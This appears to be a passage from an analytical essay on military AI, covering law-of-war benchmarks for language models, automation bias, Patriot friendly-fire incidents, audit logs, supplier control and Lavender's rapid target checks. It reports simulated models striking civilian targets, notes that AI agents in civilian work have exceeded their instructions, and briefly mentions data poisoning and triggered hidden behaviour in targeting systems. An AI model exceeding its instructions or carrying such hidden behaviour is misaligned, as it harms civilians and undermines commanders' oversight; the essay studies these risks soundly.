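Another approach is to turn orders into software before the mission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a legal officer review the rules of engagement, targeting directives and commander's intent as executable clauses, which the system would then run before every engagement. For some classes of engagement, several designated officers would each have a separate software check, and the system could use force only if every check allowed it. The paper describes this as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement at the speed of the system. But the code applies a judgement she made earlier, so it can repeat her decision about trucks on an empty road but cannot make the decision she would make on seeing a bus. The paper's example of a mission plan is for a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise, and the paper leaves lethal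 autonomous weapons to a later one.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows in simulation how rules of engagement can steer a machine. A language model gives each drone one of four roles (defend, neutralise, capture or reconnoitre), and the role sets the flight software's goal and, in some cases, its safety constraints. But the simulated arena is two-dimensional, communication has no delays, and the sensors perfectly detect everything in view, so the errors that made a third of the attacks on the busy road wrong cannot occur.

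### Tests of language models on the laws of war

Researchers have also tested whether language models know the military rules and whether they can apply them, which is harder. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Even the best models, which were most reliable on clear rules such as mission-specific limits on engagement, did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

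In one question, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by recognising the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that decision. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had nine models draft a course of action for each. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for marking the answers, and three language models applied them. A model's compliance score is the share of applicable legal constraints that its recommendations respected.

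Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85. Large open models scored between 76 and 82 per cent, and three small models between 31 and 39. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. In most violations, the model had not identified that a constraint applied. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

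The results for small models matter because a weapon without a radio link has to carry its software on board. When Li and colleagues compressed the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, to fit limited hardware, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Tests of a large model at headquarters therefore do not show how well a compressed one will comply once it is installed in a drone.

Li and colleagues also removed information from the scenarios, as often happens in war. With 60 per cent of the sentences missing, Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. When the distance to civilians was missing but the troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. Contradictory reports did more damage than missing information, because the models tended to choose one version and ignore the conflict.

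The three models that applied the checklists were also among the nine tested, so they partly graded their own work. In a sample of 27 scenarios, their verdicts matched human experts' verdicts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 92 from one of 31, but perhaps not from one of 88. The tests took place in January and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

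Each model answered only once in those scenarios, but Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, let crises develop over 14 turns. In each of 90 simulations, a single model played six fictional states, choosing from 30 actions that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The average harm Drinkall assigned to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a short test would mostly have missed.

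Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes in a run, where six states taking up to three actions a turn could take 252 actions. Half the actions on the menu were military strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Still, a ban on attacking hospitals ought to hold every time. In the simulation, a few lines of code could enforce it by deleting the option, because every target has a label, but on a real battlefield a classifier has to label the target first.

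AI agents deployed in civilian work have also exceeded their instructions, so the problem is not confined to simulations.

### Human subordinates misread orders too

A defender of AI command can reply that people are no better. Freestone himself cites vague orders that led to disaster at Gettysburg and in the Light Brigade's charge in the Crimea. The reply is fair on error rates, and software even has an advantage, because engineers can test it thousands of times before use and then correct every copy. But an error they miss will recur in every weapon that runs the software, while one officer's misreading usually affects only one unit.

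But besides interpreting an order, a good subordinate can ask what it means if it makes no sense. Machines can do this too, as the evacuation vehicle did, but somebody has to answer, and the machine first has to detect that something is unclear, which the models that chose one of two contradictory reports failed to do.

A soldier also has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and he knows that a court may punish him if he obeys it. Language models refuse too, but on different grounds. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude 8 per cent, yet Claude complied with the law more often when it did answer. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused those from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" could make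 some models refuse questions about lawful conduct. An officer cannot rely on these refusals to stop an unlawful attack.

People do not always use these abilities. Officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and soldiers have carried out plainly criminal orders. A force benefits from human judgement only if it gives people time to use it and does not punish them for doing so.

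Noticing that an order has lost its purpose is the hardest ability to write into a limit. The captain at the river wanted to hold the enemy until noon so that a field hospital could get away. If the lieutenant sees the last ambulance leave at eleven, he can stop firing and withdraw because he knows why he is there. A weapon ordered to attack anything crossing the ford until noon would go on killing for another hour without breaking any of its limits, unless the captain had thought to make the hospital's departure a condition for stopping and the weapon could detect it.

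## How much training would commanders and operators need?

Working with military AI requires at least three skills, and someone can be good at one and poor at the others. For example, a commander who must foresee every condition for stopping, such as the departure of the last ambulance, needs different practice from an analyst who must spot a bad entry on a target list.

Analysts, legal advisers and the commanders who approve targets need to judge whether a system's particular recommendation is right. Air-defence crews and drone operators supervise systems, which means staying alert for hours while a system works correctly almost all the time. Commanders, and the planners and lawyers who help them, also need to set limits before launch, which means foreseeing what a weapon will do in places and situations that nobody has seen yet.

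Under the human-AI command models, setting limits is the most important of these skills, because so many decisions are made before launch. A commander's bad limit affects every attack the weapon makes and can't be corrected once the weapon is out of contact, whereas an analyst who misjudges a recommendation affects one target, and a colleague may still notice. The commander has to understand, for example, why choosing a quieter road can do as much good as using a far better classifier. Yet the main experiments with military users have tested how they judge a system's output.

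### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong output (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject output that deserves trust, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

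*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which an AI or a human analyst usually gave advice, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their answer after seeing the advice.

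People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers rely on AI more than they should.

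The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. About half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The upper end of the curve also rests on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored in roughly the bottom third of the scale for AI background. Skill at the task seems to have mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

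Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results on AI advice below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
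| Rounds in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. This information made little difference to the public. A force would want its officers to respond as the cadets did, but the study cannot show that training was the cause. The academy selects its cadets, they were better at the task from the start, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

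Kahn and colleagues also infer from the last row that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not make them less reluctant to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because they counted everyone who did not switch to the correct answer as having rejected the advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). So the 44 per cent seems to include many cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

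*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports a larger experiment with serving personnel. According to its abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two tests. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. It is also hard to call the greater reluctance to approve strikes based on software a bias without knowing which strikes deserved approval.

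In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed trainee officers in Australia film of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference for 54 trainees, or for another 27 who saw darker, blurred footage, although a group of 27 could easily miss a moderate effect. Participants usually felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones. When the clear footage showed a person in uniform with a wrong label, they had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the person held an oddly shaped camera.

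These results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the tests were short, and the advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor on a tenth uneventful shift may therefore be far less critical than a cadet taking a twelve-minute survey.

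### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were friendly-fire incidents.

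For twelve years, the officers in charge of Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The official review, by a Defense Science Board task force (2005), found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as MIT Technology Review reports.

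The Patriot crews were following a largely automatic protocol that made sense for heavy missile attacks. But Patriots appear to have shot down only nine missiles in the whole invasion, while allied aircraft were flying in the same airspace. Letting the system act with so little human involvement in those conditions was a bad choice. Better training for the people who made it might have saved the aircraft, even if the operators had remained too trusting.

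Sceptical operators would also have struggled to check the system's output. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. The review still called Patriot a "substantial success", but its summary said the system had too much autonomy and that crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported.

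Supervision was a problem too. The general in charge of air-defence artillery worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. In 2004 he had a team from the Army's laboratory study the shootings and observe Patriot training. Adding people to a crew does not necessarily help. In an experiment described in Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, flight crews given wrong automated cues took the wrong action more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding.

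As part of the technical response, the Army's briefing called for direct communication between air-defence controllers and aircraft, and the Army reportedly sped up work on a system for tracking friendly forces. The training problem seems to have lasted longer. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, returned to it in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS. He warned that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", as quoted by Breaking Defense.

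*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It attributes differences in how people rely on the systems to each service's training, processes and policies. This puts much of the responsibility on the people who design the courses and write the procedures. The *Vincennes* used Aegis, however, so a crew from a less automated tradition can still make the opposite mistake of trusting the system too little.

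### Whom cadets want to follow

Training also affects whether people are willing to work with a machine. Lushenko and Sparrow reported in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) that US cadets preferred human-led teams. The paper calls such teams "centaurs" and teams in which a machine directs the humans "minotaurs".

Stated preferences don't measure performance, though. People may prefer an arrangement that is dangerous, and a human leader who ignores good warnings could do worse than a machine.

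Preferences can also change. Discussing the research in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare". Adam Henschke, a philosopher, replied that whether people trust a system is separate from whether it deserves their trust. A course that increases trust has therefore succeeded only if its students had trusted the system too little. Hepworth and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which a robot's performance and other attributes affected trust more than the characteristics of the people or their surroundings did. Forces should probably spend less effort on encouraging confidence and more on showing users how the system performed in tests, since the West Point cadets responded to that kind of information.

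### What armed forces teach

Nearly 60 states had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges them to train personnel who use AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and the risk of automation bias. The training clause sets no minimum hours and requires no test.

All West Point cadets learn core skills in working with AI, whatever their main subject. Defense One (2026) reported that the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024-25, partly in response to the arrival of large language models. Australia now gives its whole defence force a standard package of ethics training. Even so, 67 of the 81 trainee officers in the shooting experiments said they would benefit at least somewhat from learning more about the law and ethics of war. A commander needs that knowledge to write limits as well as to judge individual targets.

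In February 2025 the Baltic Defence College brought together academies, ministries and NATO institutions to compare their approaches. In *Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, Combes (2025) distinguishes command, which needs human judgement, from control, which AI can assist. He says it is still unresolved what skills commanders need beyond a basic understanding of AI, and how colleges can tell whether their teaching works. A study he introduces found very little use of AI at three Turkish military schools.

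These accounts describe themes and courses without giving hours, and none of the experiments compared courses of different lengths, so they provide no basis for setting a number of hours. Performance would be a better standard. The prediction exercise suggested for trials of the command models could also serve as a qualifying test, so that only commanders who usually foresee what a weapon will do may launch it. Supervisors could be tested with planted errors during ordinary shifts, long after the course has ended, with safeguards to ensure that none leads to a real attack.

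### Changing software and fading skills

A qualification of this kind would expire quickly. Combes points out that AI develops faster than colleges can revise their courses, and a single update can change which mistakes a system makes. Suppose a commander has learned that a classifier confuses buses with trucks. An update fixes this, but the classifier now sometimes mistakes ambulances for military vans. It is more accurate overall, but what she learned about when not to use it is out of date.

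The collision of the *John S. McCain* shows that the problem is older than modern AI. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes the Navy's review, which criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Forces could teach general principles in long courses and require a short lesson with each software release. If an update changes what a commander can safely delegate, she should have to qualify again before using it. This would slow updates, including those that fix dangerous faults, so a force would need a way to withdraw a faulty system while its users retrain.

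People also lose skills they do not practise, as the Patriot crews did. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave hard ethical choices to software gradually lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not test this, since it measured single decisions rather than changes over years. Still, the idea is plausible, and it is a particular problem for the command models because a commander draws on her experience of individual targets when she writes limits for a machine. If machines handle most of those targets, her successors will have to write the limits without that experience. Regular exercises without the software would preserve some of it, but they would take up time that the software was supposed to save.

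### Where training stops helping

We can reasonably expect training to teach people how a system fails, how rare targets lead to false alarms, and when to ask for another source, but it cannot supply information that nobody has. In 2009 Ray Ramos was leading an elite platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, with air support and working radios. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, and he authorised fire. Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded.

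Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close combat but not make them. His own case only partly supports this, because human judgement failed too, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. But he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Training and military culture can prepare an officer to take responsibility for a mistake even when they cannot prevent it.

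A course also cannot correct bad orders from above. Kahn and colleagues point out that when personnel follow procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, even though the result looks like automation bias. The officials who reportedly ignored the warnings before the Minab strike did so for expediency, and another lesson on old intelligence would probably not have changed that. A certificate could even make accountability worse if a force used it to blame an operator who had passed the course but had no time or means to apply it.

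## What has to be transparent, and to whom?

Training can teach an operator which questions to ask about a recommendation, but the system has to let her find the answers. She needs to know why the software recommends this target now. A commander deciding whether to use the system next week needs to know when it fails. An investigator needs a record from which to reconstruct the event, and the public and the victims need to learn what happened and why. Information that helps one of these audiences may be useless to another. For example, a bereaved family would learn almost nothing from a table of error rates that is valuable to the commander.

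In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, towards a force's own personnel, from external transparency, towards other states and the public. She expects armed forces to be much more willing to offer internal transparency. The US-led political declaration on military AI fits that expectation. Under the declaration, methods, data and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The clause, which West (2024) reproduces in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, does not mention anyone outside the defence establishment.

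### What the operator sees

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which divides the information on an operator's display into three levels. The first covers what the system is doing and what its goal is, the second covers its reasons, and the third covers its predictions and their uncertainty. If software recommends attacking a truck, for example, the first level marks the truck and the proposed attack. The second adds that the truck's shape matches a military type and that it left a known ammunition store. The third adds that the truck will probably reach a village in six minutes and has a 15 per cent chance of being civilian.

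Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while software offered a first-choice plan and an alternative for each mission. They completed eight missions with each of three displays, which added the model's levels one at a time. The software's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

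Performance and trust both rose with each level of transparency. Participants did not take longer to respond, nor did they report a heavier workload. The gain in performance is the more important result, because participants could not have achieved it just by trusting the software more in every case. They had information that exposed its mistakes. However, a display with all three levels could still have clearly presented the outdated Minab record.

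The evidence from targeting is harder to interpret. In the Israeli experiment, *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made personnel more willing to approve strikes that software had recommended. According to the abstract in Schneier, the explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's advice. Greater willingness to approve strikes is a sign of more trust, but not necessarily of better judgement. A more decisive test would attach equally fluent explanations to right and wrong recommendations, then count how often people could tell which recommendations were right.

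Such a test matters because an explanation may not describe what the model did. One common method is to train a simpler model to imitate the first, then explain the simpler one. Marijan notes that this is only an approximation, and cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly criticizes "manufactured clarity" that hides an opaque system. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli system that gave tens of thousands of Palestinian men a probability score based on surveillance data. An operator who sees only a precise-looking score of 90 cannot tell whether it is based on an intercepted order or on a phone that changed hands.

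Forces should therefore give the operator the evidence itself wherever they can: the image, its date, and anything that contradicts the recommendation. She can check a date, but she has to take a generated explanation of the model's reasoning largely on trust.

### When the system fails

A commander can make good decisions about a system without knowing how it reached any single recommendation. She does need to know its rates of false alarms and missed targets, broken down by weather, terrain and type of target, and how closely the tests resembled her operation. West argues that commanders can bear legal liability for a system if they have predictability, training and discipline. The first of these depends on the system having been tested.

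AI testing has grown, but little of it addresses military uses. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, but concludes that many more tests built around military uses are needed. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), companies mostly test in controlled, static conditions, which reveals little about how people and software behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certifying systems before contracts are awarded, so that the armed forces and Congress learn the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail.

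Suppliers can also tune a system to a test they know. Chateigner's September 2026 paper on accountability includes hidden-benchmark audits, which address this weakness by keeping the test cases secret from the supplier. A high score is then better evidence of how the system will handle new cases. The auditor still has to choose cases that resemble the war the force will fight, and replace them if they leak.

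### What a log should hold

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a US government-focused paper, illustrates what investigators need with the example of a soldier whose AI-enabled weapon breaks the law of war. A tribunal should be able to re-create the event from audit trails and other documents. The paper acknowledges that the infrastructure for this takes considerable work and makes systems more expensive.

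In a hypothetical strike, attackers hit a warehouse without knowing that displaced families are sleeping inside. A useful log would include at least these entries.

| Entry | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | A satellite image 14 months old, and that morning's drone video of the roof |
| Model version | Version 3.2, installed nine days earlier |
| Limits in force | Confidence of at least 85 per cent; no more than two expected civilian deaths |
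| Recommendation | Attack, with 91 per cent confidence and no expected civilian deaths |
| Review | An analyst had the file open for 40 seconds and did not open the image details |
| Override | None; the commander approved the attack three minutes later |

The entry for limits needs to include the name of whoever set them. Kahn and colleagues think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted, and that early reports were probably wrong to blame operators who had only seconds for each decision. If so, an inquiry that examined only the operators would miss the people who made the main decision.

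The complete warehouse log tells the inquiry exactly what happened, but not who should have known better, which is why Filler separates traceability from accountability. The analyst never saw the image's date, which looks careless. But suppose version 3.2 had moved the date to a second screen without anyone telling her, and her headquarters expected sixty files a shift. Suppose an aid agency had also emailed a liaison officer about families in warehouses, but the warning never entered the targeting system. The analyst, her trainers, the supplier, the headquarters and the liaison officer each had some chance to prevent the deaths. To judge them, the inquiry needs training records, staffing orders and correspondence, and a view of what a careful person in each post would have done.

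Even the entry for review time can mislead, because it records only how long a file was open. Analysts who know that an inquiry may examine this figure can leave files open while they do something else.

Logs are also poor at recording what people failed to do. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of accidents in systems with several autonomous machines, tested this with simulated incidents modelled partly on 42 real robot accidents. In 74 of the simulated incidents, the cause was that somebody with a duty to act had not done so. Language models that judged the incidents blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the researchers listed the person who had failed to act as a candidate. A force should be wary of asking a language model to read the log and name a culprit. Human investigators can guard against the same mistake by listing everyone's duties before they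 look at who did what.

Australia has some of the material for such a list. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the country's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function, and a record of each delegation and transfer of accountability. Investigators then know whom to question first, though holding the post does not prove that the officer was at fault.

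The record also has to survive. *SecODD* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defence, requires every decision to be reconstructable from a store that the software cannot rewrite. For the most consequential systems, it recommends a one-way channel for evidence. An inquiry can then trace which check failed and whether the user, the supplier or the infrastructure provider was in a position to prevent it. Preserving the record is easier in a data centre than in a drone that destroys itself in the attack. If the enemy is jamming the drone's radio, the log of its last minutes, when it acted alone, may be lost.

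### Would a safeguard have worked?

An inquiry usually also has to recommend changes, which means asking what would have happened if some safeguard had been in place. Chateigner's paper, which also sets out accountability roles, applies this counterfactual analysis to eight cases from 1988 to 2025. The method helps find where a safeguard could have interrupted a chain of events, but it cannot prove that the safeguard would have done so.

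It can be hard to agree on what went wrong. Kahn and colleagues blame the *Vincennes* shootdown on a crew that rejected correct output, whereas an article in Lawfare names deference to the machine as a primary cause of the 290 deaths. A safeguard that made crews doubt the computer would have helped if the Lawfare article is right, but made matters worse if Kahn and colleagues are. Better records do not always settle such disputes. This one persists even though the US Navy's inquiry had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending.

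The analyst also has to assume how people would have responded. Officials reportedly ignored warnings before Minab, which is a reason to doubt that they would have heeded another one.

The choice of cases can also bias an assessment. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) presents a method for assessing AI in physical systems and applies it to the public record of an October 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi. Only 51 of the method's 159 questions could be answered, and 50 of those answers identified a failing. The paper calls this an application of the method, not an independent validation, because the same sources informed both the coding and the interpretation. Public records of accidents consist mostly of what went wrong, so nearly any checklist will find failings in them. They leave out ordinary operations, where a safeguard meant to prevent such accidents might have stopped a lawful attack or delayed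 the defence of a ship.

Eight past cases are useful for developing proposals but provide only weak evidence for a success rate. Forces could get stronger evidence by running exercises with and without the safeguard, using both routine targets and planted errors.

### Software that a supplier controls

Armed forces may be unable to provide any of this if a company controls the software. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) starts from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that became public in March 2026. The Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about restrictions on the use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

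Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the constraints are, what gets logged, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken that control without hostile intent. It can build its own restrictions into the model, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It may also be the only one who can see why the model suppressed or altered an output, which Wei and Shu call audit asymmetry. Users may also gradually adapt their expectations to whatever the product does well.

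Audit asymmetry is the most serious of these for an investigator. In the warehouse case, the force might know it was running version 3.2 but not know what had changed since 3.1.

Wei and Shu propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts inside a structure that the state owns. The state's own software would send tasks to the models, apply the limits, require human approval, and log each model's version, prompts and outputs along with any human intervention. It could also return to an earlier version after a bad update. This arrangement would give investigators much of what they need even if the model stayed closed. They could rerun the same inputs on the same version, provided the supplier had kept it. They still could not see inside the model, so contracts would have to give cleared investigators access to the supplier's records. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they have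 not tested the design.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks, partly to avoid dependence on one vendor. Having several suppliers strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position, but it does not make any of the models easier to understand, and commanders will have to learn the different mistakes each one makes.

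Wei and Shu treat a supplier's restrictions mainly as a loss of state authority, but such restrictions can also be an outside check on the state. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal drafted for Google, would have a review body privately advise the company's chief scientist and chief executive. If they overruled it, a yearly report to all the company's AI employees would disclose this. The proposal also includes auditing that respects classification. These measures could restrain the company, but its employees cannot replace a court or a parliament. An operator also still needs to know when a supplier's rule has changed what she sees.

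### Secrecy, and what the victims can learn

Armed forces have good reasons to keep much of this secret. Marijan accepts that openness about how a system works can show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists ways to exploit such knowledge: corrupting the training data, feeding the system false sensor readings, or planting hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal. If a force published the 85 per cent threshold and the features its classifier relies on, the enemy could disguise trucks to score 84. A full log might also expose an informant or a drone's position. Such disclosures could get soldiers killed, and civilians too if the enemy used them to make buses resemble trucks.

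The case for secrecy covers thresholds, sensor data, sources and unrepaired weaknesses. It is much weaker for hiding that a satellite image was 14 months old or that nobody checked it, since a force can disclose both without explaining how its classifier works. Some of the reasons for secrecy also expire, for example when a force has repaired the flaw. States have disclosed some information in more sensitive areas. Marijan notes that some have exchanged information about the number of their nuclear delivery systems and the approximate number of warheads.

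A legislature can examine some of what the public cannot see. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), US law already requires quarterly briefings to the congressional defence committees on all offensive and significant defensive military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. A similar duty for AI-assisted strikes could cover the number of strikes, the system versions used and the errors found. The cyber briefings cover the previous quarter, so they do not delay operations. Their value depends on whether members can demand the underlying records, because briefers could otherwise leave out failures.

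*Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which an institution explains a decision but nobody has a real ability to verify or contest it. For example, a military might state publicly that a human approved every target, when no outsider can check what the human saw. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that public records are rarest for the systems used in defence and intelligence, where harm is most often impossible to undo.

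A useful account for the families in the warehouse would state that the attack was deliberate, what the attackers believed the building was and why, which check failed, who was responsible for that check, and what has happened to that person since. It would not need to include code or sensor data. A reviewer with security clearance, from outside the chain of command, could compare the account with the log and certify that nothing important was missing. The unpublished Minab review may contain most of these answers, but the families there have no way to find out.

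## How much time does human judgement need?

An operator can use the date on a satellite image only if she has time to read it. Suppose a headquarters has to check 1,000 targets in a day. If each check takes an analyst two hours, the work takes 2,000 hours and requires 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts, whereas at 20 seconds per target, one analyst can finish in less than six hours.

| Time per target | Analyst-hours for 1,000 targets | Analysts on eight-hour shifts |
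|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |

The number of targets is realistic. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* (Perez, 2026) cites reports of more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in recent US operations, or about 1,250 a day. Both figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other. Woodcock and Dorsey add that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, spending two hours checking each target would take 6,000 analysts a day.

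A force that plans a war can check its targets beforehand, so it can carry out a thousand strikes in a day without rushing the checks. Twenty-five analysts could spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets in ten days. Targets that turn up during the fighting don't get this preparation. According to the reports Woodcock and Dorsey cite, the language model Grok generated 2,000 of the 5,000 targets. The time available to check those targets depends on how long before the strikes Grok generated them.

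Software can also save time that people could spend on checking. Admiral Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. CSET quotes him and describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If those 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and spent a whole eight-hour shift checking them, each target would get just under ten minutes of one person's time. Faster software gives people longer to consider each target only if the force does not use the saved time to attack more targets.

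### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Israeli system Lavender scored people in Gaza on their resemblance to militants. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that in the war's first weeks the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army did not require officers to examine why the software had chosen someone, or the raw intelligence behind the choice. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

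At about 20 seconds per name, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If each name took two hours, 250 analysts would need 37 working days.

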